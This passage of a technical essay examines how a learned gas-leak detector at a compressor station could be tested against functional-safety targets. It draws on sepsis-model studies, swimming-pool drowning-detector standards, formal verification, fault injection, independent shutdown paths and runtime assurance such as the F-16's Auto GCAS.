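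| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold needed | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 82% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 85% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 90% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 92% | 35 | 20% |

All four had adjusted the model to their own patients, yet they needed very different thresholds. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases. Even these results may overstate the model's performance, because clinicians saw the alerts and may have responded by ordering tests and antibiotics, which were part of the study's definition of sepsis.

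Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem with a silent trial covering 198,494 visits, in which clinicians did not see the scores. They compared the model's predictions with three established definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, sepsis occurred in 1.2, 2.0 or 2.9 per cent of visits, and the AUC for the same predictions was 94, 85 or 89 per cent respectively.

A detector's test results also depend on whether researchers score patients or predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, covered 31,951 hospital stays. With one score for each stay, the model had an AUC of 86 per cent and gave six false alerts for every true one. When the researchers assessed its predictions hour by hour, the AUC fell to 62 per cent and the false alerts rose to 24 for every true one. The per-stay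 method had ignored false alerts early in the stays of patients who later developed sepsis.

Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC dropped to 53 per cent. They think early false alerts suppressed later, useful ones. Their hour-by-hour result was worse than in the other two 2026 studies, which found 75 to 86 per cent over the next 4 to 12 hours. But Tuttle's team tested the general version of the model, without local training, and calculated the figure differently.

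### Ten decisions a second

The sepsis model makes 96 predictions per patient a day, while a detector that examines ten frames a second makes 864,000 decisions a day, or about 315 million a year. To stay within the station's limit of one spurious trip a year, the detector could raise a false alarm on no more than about 3 frames in a billion, assuming that frames are independent and every false alarm closes the valves. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the allowance in Blakely's study, it would raise a false alarm every 100 seconds on average.

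Designers therefore often require several positive frames before the system acts. *SafeGuard ASF* (2026) describes a monitoring robot in a simulated factory. To detect overheating equipment, the robot analyses temperatures about 12 times a second and waits for a sustained rise, because brief changes had caused false alarms. The next table shows how many spurious trips would occur each year if frames were independent.

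| Chance of a false alarm per frame | One frame needed | Two in a row | Three in a row | Four in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1 million | 31,000 | 310 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 315,000 | 315 | 0.3 | 0.0003 |

This calculation treats errors in successive frames as independent, but a cloud of steam that looks like gas in one frame will probably look like gas in the next. The calculation therefore gives only three frames, which take a fraction of a second, for a detector with a 0.1 per cent error rate. Suppose 500 steam clouds drift past the camera each year and the network mistakes one in 50 for gas the whole time it is visible. The network would then cause ten spurious trips a year, and requiring it to detect gas in three frames in a row would prevent hardly any of them.

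The system has to wait until most of the steam has gone. If nine in ten of these clouds disperse within ten seconds, a ten-second wait cuts spurious trips to one a year, just within the limit. The wait also uses 10 of the detector's 12 seconds in the response-time budget.

Waiting for repeated detections before raising an alarm can also cause misses. Suppose the network recognises a leak in 95 per cent of frames, and each frame's result is independent of the others. The chance that it recognises the leak in all 100 frames of a ten-second period is 0.6 per cent, so the designers might require 80 positive frames out of 100 instead. This leak would almost certainly meet that threshold, but a fainter one that the network recognises in 70 per cent of frames would meet it in only about 2 per cent of such periods. *Edge-Aware and Content-Adaptive Infrared Gas Leak Detection for Industrial Safety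 Monitoring* (2025) recommends measuring how many weak leaks a detector catches, along with its false alarms and delay, instead of relying on general accuracy scores.

The owner therefore cannot work out from a supplier's per-frame accuracy how often the station will shut down by mistake or miss a leak, because both depend on how errors cluster in time and on the rule for triggering a shutdown from the results of individual frames.

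### Don't conventional software and people fail too?

Defenders of learned detectors can reply that conventional systems also fail in situations their designers did not foresee. The British count of control-system incidents supports them, because the largest share began in the specification. People make mistakes too. Clinicians miss sepsis, and Wong and colleagues found that when the second Epic model caught a case, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians, depending on the site. Rejecting a detector for being imperfect would be unreasonable if the alternative is a tired operator watching eight screens.

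The reply is weaker for finding faults before an accident. Inspectors can find a gap in a written rule by checking tables like Darlington's row by row, but they can't check a network's weights this way. Programmers can often trace a fault in conventional software to a few lines and correct it, whereas retraining a network to correct a fault may change its response to pictures it used to get right.

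People also have an advantage in unfamiliar conditions. An operator who can't see through fog usually knows it and can send someone to check. Dario and colleagues note that networks are often overconfident when they are wrong, and that they can fail even on pictures similar to their training data. A second network can look for unfamiliar inputs, but the National Academies warn that its measured accuracy depends on how well the test examples represent future surprises, which nobody can check before the system enters service. If a company installs the same network at 100 stations, they all share its blind spots, while 100 operators are less likely to overlook the same things.

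Outperforming the operators is also a lower standard than meeting the station's PFD. Suppose operators miss one leak in 10 and the detector misses one in 50. The detector would be worth adding alongside the operators, but it would still miss about six times as many leaks as the station's specification allows.

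## What tests can be required of a learned component?

The compressor station's owner can require three things from the supplier, even though the owner cannot check a neural network's weights row by row. The first is a written specification, followed by workshop tests with recorded and simulated leaks, and finally tests at the station with real gas.

### An operating domain and a limit on misses

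The owner first has to define the operating domain in checkable terms. Dario and colleagues did this for a network that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. Their domain sets numerical limits on six quantities. For example, the aircraft has to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away, within 4 degrees of the runway's line, and rolled no more than 10 degrees to either side. The domain also requires clear daylight and a single, fully visible runway.

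Because the specification set numerical limits, the training pictures could be checked against them. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 pictures (64 per cent) were inside the domain, and the researchers removed the rest. They could not have found this out if the specification had said "a normal approach".

Weather is harder to define precisely. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the example of a network that recognises stop signs for a self-driving car. He lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Together they make 1,728 combinations, and the data have to include every one that can occur in practice. One picture of each is achievable, but 299 separate tests of each would come to more than half a million. The levels also need definitions that a technician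 can measure, such as "visibility down to 100 metres" rather than "high fog".

The second part of the specification is the number of misses the owner will accept. Hawkins starts from the number of stop signs a car may miss in 1,000 miles and derives a requirement to detect a sign in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres. He then includes this in a composite score, mean average precision, which also reflects false detections and how accurately the network places each sign. A composite score makes networks easier to compare, but it can stay the same while misses increase if false detections fall. For a shutdown function, the owner should keep the limit on misses separate.

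The limit should also differ between kinds of leak, because missing a large jet is worse than missing a seep. These invented limits add up to the 0.003 available for the station's cameras and network:

| Kind of leak | Share of leaks | Highest miss probability | Contribution | Tests without a miss, 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large jet | 20% | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 2,995 |
| Medium leak | 50% | 0.002 | 0.0010 | 1,497 |
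| Small leak, clear air | 20% | 0.005 | 0.0010 | 598 |
| Small leak, fog | 10% | 0.008 | 0.0008 | 373 |

Demonstrating every row separately would take 5,463 tests, compared with 998 for the overall figure. Most owners would probably demonstrate the overall figure and set looser minimum results for each kind of leak, so that good performance on medium leaks cannot hide a failure to detect jets.

### A test set the developer never sees

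The supplier needs one set of pictures for training the network and another for choosing between versions of it. Both sets influence the finished detector, so neither gives a fair estimate of its miss rate. The owner therefore needs a third set that the supplier has never seen. In Hawkins's example, people who took no part in the development create this third set.

Closely related pictures also have to stay in the same set. Dario and colleagues divided theirs by runway, because pictures of the same runway are too similar to split between sets. They trained the network on 22 runways, tuned it on 5 others, and tested it on another 79. For leaks, the equivalent is to keep all the film from one station, or at least from one release, in the same set.

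Training data and test data need different mixes. Hawkins wants equal numbers of each sign in the training set, so that the network sees enough of the rare ones, but not in the verification set. A test set meant to estimate the miss rate should follow the operational profile. He also adds especially difficult pictures to the verification set, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. These pictures are good for finding faults, but they distort the estimated miss rate unless the analyst corrects for them. For example, a detector that misses none of 500 leaks in clear air and 10 of 500 in fog has a raw miss rate of 1 per cent. If only a fifth of real leaks happen in fog, the corrected rate is 0.4 per cent.

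The supplier should also get few attempts at the test. Suppose 20 versions of a detector, all with a miss probability of 0.01, each face a fresh set of 299 leaks. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Reusing the same set is worse, because the supplier can adjust the network to detect the leaks it missed. An owner can reduce both problems by reporting only a pass or a fail, limiting the number of submissions and replacing the set after a failure.

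A sealed test set supports claims only about leaks and sites like those in the recordings. Hawkins's pictures were taken on German roads with a different camera from the car's, although the car is for Britain. The developers remove signs that Britain doesn't use and argue that the two cameras are comparable. This is reasonable for training, but testing the component for British roads requires pictures taken there.

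### What mathematicians can prove about a network

Formal verification proves a statement about every input in a defined range, whereas testing checks a network on one input at a time. In the simplest method, a program takes the lowest and highest value of each input and calculates, step by step, the limits on the network's output. Suppose a tiny network reports gas when 3a − 2b is more than 1, where a and b are the brightness of two pixels. If a is between 0.6 and 0.7 and b is between 0.1 and 0.2, the lowest possible value of 3a − 2b is 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.4. This is more than 1, so the network reports gas for every combination of a and b in those ranges.

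Larger networks are difficult to verify because many of their neurons output zero when their total input is negative and pass the total on unchanged when it is positive. If a neuron could do either within the range of inputs being checked, the verification program may have to examine both cases. With 300 such neurons, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verification programs rule out most of them by calculating limits on the neurons' values, but these limits become looser with each layer.

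The best-known early success in proving properties of neural networks involved ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers wanted to replace a lookup table of more than two gigabytes with 45 small neural networks. Each had five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and 300 neurons in six layers. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University used a method called Reluplex to prove several properties of these networks. For example, they proved that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network does not advise that there is no conflict.

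This worked partly because the networks were small and partly because they had only five measured inputs, so an engineer could write down exactly what "straight ahead and approaching" means. An infrared picture has 327,680 inputs, and nobody can write a formula that covers every picture containing gas. Most of the statements that can be proved about a leak detector therefore concern small changes to one particular picture, and proofs for 1,000 pictures do not cover the next one.

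Restricting the kind of change makes the problem easier. A simple model of haze mixes every pixel with white:

hazy pixel = (1 − h) × original pixel + h × white

A single number, h, sets the haze level for the whole image, so the program searches one dimension instead of hundreds of thousands. Hawkins uses a method of this kind, DeepCert, and reports that the chosen network still meets its required score up to a haze level of 0.5. He doesn't separate the parts of this result that were proved from those that came from ordinary tests. The method also adds haze as an even layer of white, which doesn't reproduce the way real fog thickens with distance.

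Formal proofs still do not scale to large networks, so the owner can ask for them mainly for the conventional logic around the network, and perhaps for how the network responds to changes in haze or brightness in selected images. Neither kind of proof shows how often the network will miss something it should detect.

### Simulated leaks and real hardware

A simulator can create leaks that nobody would stage, such as a full-pressure jet beside a running compressor. It can vary the wind, background and leak position thousands of times. Engineers can first run the network alone, then connect the simulator to the actual equipment in a hardware-in-the-loop test. For the station, the simulator would send pictures to the detector's own computer at the camera's normal rate, and the real logic solver would receive the result.

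The hardware matters because a network that needs 3 seconds on the developer's machine might need 15 on the cheaper computer installed at the station. The response-time budget allows the detector 12 seconds and the logic solver 1. A hardware-in-the-loop test can measure both response times, including when several cameras detect gas at once and the computer is busiest.

Synthetic pictures may differ from real ones in ways that affect a network. Dario and colleagues trained their runway network on synthetic pictures made with Google Earth. They left out the real film available in their source of test pictures, so their results cover only synthetic ones. Hawkins fills gaps in the data with artificial fog, rain and glare, some of it made with generative AI, and has people inspect a random sample. Inspectors can catch obvious errors, but a network can respond to differences too small for a person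 to see.

A better check is to recreate real releases. Technicians film 40 controlled releases, engineers reproduce each one in the simulator, and the team compares the detector's answers. The real miss rate cannot be higher than

simulated miss rate + rate at which the detector catches the simulated leak but misses the real one

If the answers agree for all 40 pairs, the second rate is below about 0.07 at 95 per cent confidence. By this argument, even a million simulated leaks without a miss would show only that the real miss probability is below about 0.07. Lowering this limit to 0.003 would take 998 agreeing pairs, which is as many real releases as the owner would need without a simulator.

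A simulator reduces the number of physical gas-release tests needed only if engineers have other grounds for trusting it, such as laboratory measurements of how the gas absorbs infrared light. It is more useful for finding conditions in which the detector may fail. If the detector performs poorly on simulated thin jets of gas in front of warm pipes, technicians can stage those releases first.

### Fault injection

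The tests so far assume a clean, working camera. In fault injection, engineers damage part of the system on purpose and check whether it still detects the hazard or at least warns somebody. The station's pass marks in this list are invented.

| Fault | How technicians create it | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty lens | Smear the lens with oil, then release gas | Leak detected in time, or a fault alarm before the release |
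| Lost frames | Delete half the pictures at random | Leak detected in time, or a fault alarm within 10 seconds |
| Frozen image | Send the same picture repeatedly | Fault alarm within 10 seconds |
| Camera out of position | Turn the camera by 10 degrees | Fault alarm within 60 seconds |
| Overloaded computer | Run other programs on it | Leak detected in time, or a fault alarm within 10 seconds |

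A frozen image is the most misleading of these, because the network receives a clear picture with no gas in it. The stuck gauge at Buncefield was misleading in the same way. A frozen image is easy to detect without AI. Electrical noise always makes successive pictures from a working infrared camera differ slightly, so a few lines of ordinary software can raise an alarm when two are identical.

Engineers can also test a network by altering recorded pictures. Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of damage to 2,212 pictures, each at three strengths. The network got 20 per cent of the undamaged pictures wrong, under a strict rule that counted a badly placed runway as an error. The heaviest fog raised this to 29 per cent, the heaviest blur to 62 per cent and the heaviest noise to 82 per cent. An owner who knew only that the network "tolerates fog" would have no warning about noise, which an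 ageing sensor can cause.

Image damage simulated in software is easy to produce and repeat, but oil on a real lens may not resemble a blur filter, so some of the tests should use real dirt. Fault injection also covers only the faults that testers thought of.

### Detectors of unfamiliar input

Some suppliers add a second program that decides whether the network's answer deserves trust. When the program rejects a picture, the system can raise an alarm or switch to other sensors. Dario and colleagues compared three types on the runway pictures:

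- A domain monitor uses other instruments to check whether the aircraft is within the limits in the specification. It contains only written rules, so engineers can verify it in the usual way.
- An input monitor measures each picture's brightness, colour saturation, edges and overall variety. It rejects a picture when any of these is extreme compared with the training pictures.
- A model monitor looks at values inside the network and rejects an answer when they fall outside the range seen during correct detections.

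The researchers measured how often each monitor caught an error, let one through, and rejected a correct answer. Together, the three monitors caught errors on 9.7 per cent of the pictures, let errors through on 10.5 per cent, and rejected correct answers on 31.1 per cent.

The monitors caught 48 per cent of the errors but rejected 41 per cent of all the pictures. Rejecting 41 per cent at random would have caught about 41 per cent of the errors. The network was wrong on 18 per cent of the pictures that the monitors accepted, compared with 20 per cent of all the pictures. These figures slightly understate the performance of the domain monitor, which is meant to reject pictures outside the limits even when the network happens to be right. The model monitor had the best ratio of errors caught to pictures rejected, catching a fifth of the errors while rejecting about a tenth of the pictures.

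The results for the input monitor on damaged pictures follow the same pattern. These percentages come from the researchers' figures.

| Pictures | Network wrong | Errors rejected | All pictures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 40% |
| Medium fog | 26% | 76% | 79% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 95% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 39% | 16% | 19% |
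| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 100% |

In every row, the monitor rejects about the same share of the network's errors as it does of all pictures. It can detect unusual pictures, but it gives little indication of whether the network's answer is wrong. Frosted-glass blur is the worst case, because it nearly doubles the network's errors but hardly affects what the monitor measures.

The monitor could still be useful at the compressor station for switching to conventional gas sensors in fog, because it rejected 95 per cent of the heavily fogged pictures. The owner should test it for that purpose, with one pass mark for rejecting foggy pictures and another for accepting clear ones.

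Time when the monitor rejects the pictures also counts towards the probability of failure on demand (PFD). If this happens 10 per cent of the time and nothing else can close the valves during those periods, the function will miss about one leak in ten, however good the network is. Dario and colleagues consider the availability they achieved too low for safety-critical use.

### How swimming pools stage a drowning

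After the workshop tests, the owner needs to know whether the installed system works at this site. Public swimming pools already have a standard test for a camera-based detector of rare emergencies. ISO's *Public swimming pools* (ISO 20380, 2017) covers computer vision systems that raise an alarm when somebody is lying on the bottom. ISO reviewed it in 2023 and left it in force.

According to *Drowning Detection Systems* (2021), a study by the British leisure industry body ukactive, testers use a dummy that has to be 65 to 100 centimetres long, weigh 4 to 10 kilograms out of the water, and wear a woman's dark one-piece swimsuit. They divide the pool into a grid, with 54 positions for a 25 by 17 metre pool. At each position, they lower the dummy to the bottom and time how long the alarm takes to sound.

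| Requirement | Pass mark in ISO 20380 |
|---|---|
| Time to alarm | A fixed value of no more than 15 seconds |
| Counted as a detection | Alarm within 2 seconds of that value, early or late |
| Detection rate | At least 80 per cent |
| Swimmer standing still in shallow water | Alarm at no more than two of five positions |
| False alarms in normal use | No more than five a day for each pool, averaged over 30 days |

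The system cannot go into use until it passes the full test in the pool where it is installed. Staff then repeat the full test every six months and run a short test every day before opening, with a dummy at a random position.

These pass marks are low for a safety function. A detection rate of 80 per cent means a miss probability of 0.2, twice the highest value allowed at SIL 1. Even detecting the dummy at all 54 positions would only show that the miss probability is below about 0.054. The standing test is also lenient, since a system that raised an alarm for half of all people standing still would have an even chance of passing. The low marks make more sense for a system that ISO intends to support lifeguards who are also watching the pool. The station's detector closes the valves by itself, so its owner could copy the test method but would need stricter pass marks.

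In 2019, ukactive tested four systems from different manufacturers, each in a different pool. The researchers ran the standard test and a second test using a lifelike dummy the size of a child of about eight. They repeated shorter versions of both with at least ten swimmers in the water.

| Test | Positions | Detected within 2 seconds of the set time | Detected within 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
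| Standard dummy, empty pool | 192 | 46% | 84% |
| Standard dummy, swimmers present | 96 | 36% | 81% |
| Child-sized dummy, empty pool | 192 | 48% | 85% |
| Child-sized dummy, swimmers present | 96 | 22% | 66% |

In the standard test, the systems together scored 46 per cent, far short of the 80 per cent required. Much of the shortfall came from early alarms, which are no danger to a drowning person. Allowing alarms up to five seconds early raises the result to 73 per cent. The testers also had to judge by eye when the dummy stopped moving, which adds error to a test with a two-second margin. But timing rules don't explain why 31 of the 192 dummies had set off no alarm after 30 seconds.

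The last row matters most for designing an acceptance test. Using a smaller dummy made no difference in an empty pool, and adding swimmers made little difference to detection of the standard dummy within 30 seconds. But a third of the smaller dummies went undetected when swimmers were in the pool. A team that changed one condition at a time would have concluded that neither mattered much. The standard requires a test in an empty pool and only suggests an additional test in normal use.

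Detection also depended on the dummy's position. With swimmers present, the systems detected the standard dummy in 9 of 16 corners and the child-sized dummy in 25 of 64. Results also varied widely between the pools, but each pool had a different system, so it is unclear from the study whether poor results were due to the system or the pool.

A German guideline published in 2019 addresses some of these weaknesses. According to Ukactive, the guideline requires testing under working conditions, a detection rate of 90 per cent and no false alarms in the standing test. The dummy's swimsuit should contrast as little as possible with the pool.

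A new international standard would cover emergencies that the old one leaves out, since a person floating face down never reaches the bottom. DIN's *Public swimming pools* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body, lists it as a draft from February 2026. ISO's *Public Swimming Pools* (2026), the draft itself, defines three behaviours:

- A struggling person goes under at least three times in 45 seconds, for at least 20 seconds in total.
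- A person who sinks without a struggle stays under for 30 seconds.
- An inactive person floats face down for 45 seconds.

Under the draft, trained people act out the behaviours where possible, and testers should take gender, age and ethnicity into account. A system has to recognise the behaviour in at least 80 per cent of all tests and at least 60 per cent of the tests for each behaviour, so it cannot pass if it always misses one of the three. With only one test for each area of 4 by 4 metres, though, a pool of 24 by 16 metres would have about eight tests for each behaviour, and five successes would meet the 60 per cent minimum. The draft allows 15 false notifications a day, three times the older limit. It is unfinished in places and leaves open whether the time limit for a floating person is 30 or 45 seconds.

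### Controlled releases at the compressor station

Technicians can stage leaks in much the same way. They divide the station into areas, release a measured flow of gas in each, and time the response from the moment they open the gas supply. The pool results suggest several improvements to a simple grid:

- Combine difficult conditions, such as a small release in fog with the compressors running.
- Include the edges of each camera's view and places partly hidden by pipework.
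- Use the same gas as the pipeline, at a similar temperature, because a warm release from a cylinder may look different on an infrared camera.
- Stage harmless events too, such as steam and vehicle exhaust, and count any response as a failure.
- Draw the times and places at random, and don't tell the detector's operators in advance.

An early detection should count as a success if gas is actually present, because only the upper time limit matters to safety for a shutdown function.

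The number of releases needed depends on the miss probability the owner wants to demonstrate. Detecting 59 releases in a row supports a miss probability below 0.05, and detecting 998 in a row supports the 0.003 that the station needs. Few owners would stage 998 releases at every station, so a more realistic plan is to demonstrate the 0.003 once, with releases spread across many stations, and then use about 60 at each new station to look for local problems such as a badly aimed camera. Those 60 could reveal a large drop in performance but could easily miss a small one. If the miss probability at the new station were 0.01, more than three times the target, the detector would still have a 55 per cent chance of catching all 60 leaks.

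The evidence for large jets has to come from specialised test sites, recordings and simulation, because nobody can safely stage one at the station.

### Silent trials

Once the detector is installed, the owner can run a silent trial, also called shadow operation. Hospitals see enough cases to learn about both misses and false alerts this way. Dutta and colleagues' silent trial of the Epic sepsis model included about 2,400 to 5,800 sepsis cases, depending on the definition of sepsis, which was enough to measure both accurately.

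At the station, where leaks are rare, a silent trial mainly measures spurious trips. The owner's limit of one a year is about 1,800 times stricter than the five false alarms a day allowed for a swimming pool. The trial can also reveal practical problems that no test set contains, such as a spider on the lens or a camera that restarts every night. It also shows how often the unfamiliar-input monitor rejects the pictures, and therefore how many hours a year the station would depend on other sensors.

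The owner can learn more from the trial by staging releases during it. Technicians record the time and place of each release in a sealed log, and afterwards compare the log with the detector's record. This tests the detector in the usual traffic and weather, without anyone preparing the cameras beforehand.

### Can a learned component meet the conventional standard?

The answer depends on the claim. For the station's detector, these methods would support the following conclusions.

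| Claim | Can a learned component meet it? | Evidence and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Yes | Hardware-in-the-loop tests time the detector and logic solver, and controlled releases time the whole chain. The limit has to apply to every leak, since an average can hide slow detections. |
| Fail-safe behaviour | Partly | Fault injection can show that a lost signal or frozen image raises an alarm. A network that overlooks gas in a clear picture gives no sign that anything is wrong. |
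| PFD of 0.01 | Yes, with considerable effort | The detector needs 299 separate, realistic demands without a miss. If it has only 0.003 of the chain's 0.01, it needs 998. |
| PFD of 0.001 or below | Rarely, from these tests alone | At least 2,995 separate demands are needed, and more if the rest of the chain uses part of the allowance. Simulation and proofs do not yet replace them. |
| Behaviour outside the operating domain | No | Tests inside the domain do not support any claim about conditions beyond it. A monitor can recognise some of those conditions and hand over to other protection, but it will overlook others. |

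## How much can an independent shutdown path take over?

The owner of the compressor station can avoid most of the 998 tests by depending less on the detector. The owner could base most of the safety claim on a second path to the valves that has no learned component, and keep the detector as added protection. This path could be a pressure-drop trip, in which a transmitter measures the pressure in the pipework and a fixed rule closes the valves if the pressure falls unusually fast. The established tests apply to this path.

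ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a guidance document, sorts uses of AI by their effect on safety. Usage level A1 is for AI that can make decisions automatically inside a safety-related system. Level C is for AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly. This includes AI that clearly reduces risk further but whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. The station's detector would fit that description only if the pressure trip and the valves met the limit of 0.01 without it.

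### Either path, or both

Suppose the detector misses 5 per cent of leaks, far more than its original share allowed, and the pressure trip misses 2 per cent. Also suppose the detector causes 0.6 spurious trips a year and the pressure trip 0.3. Engineers call the layout one out of two if either path can close the valves, and two out of two if both have to agree. The table leaves out the valves and assumes that the paths fail independently.

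| Layout | Leaks missed | Spurious trips a year |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 5% | 0.6 |
| Pressure trip alone | 2% | 0.3 |
| One out of two | 0.1% | 0.9 |
| Two out of two | 6.9% | Almost none |
| Two out of three, with another sensor that misses 2% | 0.24% | Almost none |

One-out-of-two voting misses a leak only if both paths miss it, so the probability is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. However, the spurious trips from the two paths add up, here to just under the limit of one a year. Two-out-of-two voting misses a leak if either path does, which makes it worse than the detector alone. It also lets the detector block the pressure trip, so the detector no longer only adds protection.

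The "almost none" entries also depend on the two paths being independent. Venting gas during maintenance could lower the pressure and form a visible cloud, causing both paths to report a leak at the same time.

### When both paths miss the same leak

Now suppose the pressure trip also fails in a fifth of the detector's misses. Together, the two paths then fail to catch 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 of all leaks, ten times as many as before. They also share the isolation valves, which have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.005 if technicians test them about every four and a half months.

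| Case | Both paths miss | Valve fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths fail independently | 0.1% | 0.5% | About 0.6% |
| Trip fails in a fifth of the detector's misses | 1.0% | 0.5% | About 1.5% |

The limit is 1 per cent, so the station passes in the first case and fails in the second, although neither path on its own has become less reliable. Without the detector, the pressure trip and the valve would miss about 2.5 per cent of leaks, so the owner still needs the detector to meet the limit.

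The two paths can miss the same leaks without sharing any equipment. Suppose 4 per cent of leaks are very small, and each path misses half of those at random. The pressure trip catches every larger leak, and the detector misses about 3 per cent of them. Overall, the detector misses 5 per cent of leaks, the trip misses 2 per cent, and 1 per cent get past both, as in the failing case. Separate cables and computers would not reduce this overlap, because the cause is the size of the leak.

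Duplicate equipment has a similar problem. Suppose the owner adds a second isolation valve in series, so that closing either one is enough. The chance that both have hidden faults grows with the square of the time since the last test, and averages (λτ)²/3. Here λτ is 0.01, so the pair would have a PFD of about 0.00003 if the valves failed independently. Engineers usually assume that a fraction β of failures disables both. The pair's PFD is then approximately

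βλτ/2 + ((1 − β)λτ)²/3

With β at 10 per cent, this is about 0.0005, which is about 16 times the independent figure, and nearly all of it comes from shared causes. The second valve would still remove about nine-tenths of the valves' contribution, but the total in the failing case would drop only to 1.05 per cent because the two detection paths would still miss the same small leaks.

The value of β is often uncertain. *Common cause failures in safety-instrumented systems* notes that few researchers outside the nuclear industry had systematically studied such failures in the field. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, provide β values and checklists for different types of equipment, based on operating experience. The owner can't use values for pairs of similar valves to estimate how often a camera and a pressure transmitter will miss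 the same leak, and has to test that directly.

### Testing for independence

The most direct test presents both paths with the same leaks and records each response separately. Separate tests would show the 5 per cent and 2 per cent miss rates, but not how often both paths miss the same leak. With 0.5 per cent allowed for valve failure, both paths can miss the same leak no more than about 0.5 per cent of the time. Demonstrating this at 95 per cent confidence takes 598 releases with at least one path responding every time, which is little better than 998.

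The owner can do much better by finding out which leaks the pressure trip misses. Because the trip follows a fixed rule, engineers can calculate how fast the pressure falls for a hole of a given size and identify the leaks that are too small to trigger it. If the trip misses 2 per cent of leaks, the detector has to catch at least three-quarters of those. Testing the detector on eleven different releases of this kind, and detecting them all, would support the claim that it does so at 95 per cent confidence. A detector that misses half of such leaks would have about one chance in 2,000 of passing.

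These 11 releases are also small enough to stage on site. The saving holds only if the 2 per cent figure is right and the releases cover the places and weather in which such leaks occur.

Technicians also have to look for shared equipment. The tests below are invented for the station.

| What the paths might share | Test | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Switch off each supply in turn, then simulate a leak | At least one path closes the valves, or they have already closed |
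| Network | Disconnect it, then overload it with traffic | Pressure trip closes the valves on time |
| Computer | Crash the detector's computer, then make it report "no gas" continuously | Pressure trip closes the valves on time |
| Valve controls | Let each path command the valves alone | Valves close within their limit both times |
| Maintenance | Bypass one path, then try to bypass the other | The system refuses the second bypass |

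Nuclear plants have tested electrical independence before start-up for decades. NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for DG-1294* describes a 1973 guide on checking that each group of equipment is connected to its intended supply, that the groups are electrically separate and that the backup works. The NRC later withdrew the guide because other guidance covered the same material. A similar test at the station would switch off one supply and check what loses power. If switching off the detector's supply also cuts power to the pressure transmitter, the transmitter is connected to the wrong circuit.

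### Handing control to a simpler system

Some shutdowns take a single action, such as closing valves, but an aircraft or a running compressor may need continued control. Runtime assurance is designed for such cases. A simple system monitors a complex controller and switches control to a verified fallback when the system nears an unsafe state. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces the idea to the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller with a verified one.

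The layout misses a demand if the monitor fails to detect the danger, the switch fails, the hand-over comes too late or the fallback cannot handle the situation. An unnecessary hand-over is the equivalent of a spurious trip. It may be less disruptive than a shutdown because the machine keeps running, but taking control from a pilot close to the ground can be dangerous.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain that the monitor has to hand over control while the fallback can still keep the system within its limits. A car travelling at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall, has not hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent the crash.

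Suppose a learned controller sets the speed of the station's compressor, the pipework can withstand 90 bar, and the pressure can rise by 2 bar a second. Detecting the rise, switching control and slowing the compressor take 5 seconds altogether. The pressure can rise by 10 bar in that time, so the monitor has to act by 80 bar. At 3 bar a second, it would have to act by 75 bar, because a hand-over at 80 would let the pressure reach 95.

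The acceptance test should therefore command the fastest rise the compressor can physically produce, first in a simulator and then at reduced pressure on site. A test with the controller's usual gentle changes would make the hand-over look easier than it is.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify the monitor and fallback again each time they change the complex controller. A company could retrain the network every month and keep the same safety evidence. In the compressor example, this works only if the monitor's limit already allows for the worst commands any controller could send.

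Even with an independent shutdown path, a bad controller can increase the risk by creating more demands on that path. If a retrained network pushes the pressure to the limit twice a year instead of once in ten years, the shutdown path faces 20 times as many demands and, at the same probability of failure on demand, would let through 20 times as many accidents. Hobbs and colleagues therefore do not treat runtime assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

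### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter aircraft already use runtime assurance, with a human pilot as the complex controller. In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona, and the aircraft went into a dive. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

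The Air Force had tested the system with deliberate dives. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in over 141 flight hours. The final flight recreated typical F-16 accidents and also checked that the system stayed inactive during safe low flying. According to NASA, the designers' first priority was to do no harm, followed by not impeding the pilot and then preventing collisions. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, published by AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that worked on the system, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. A count of rescues is not enough to calculate a miss rate, which also requires the number of times the system was needed and failed.

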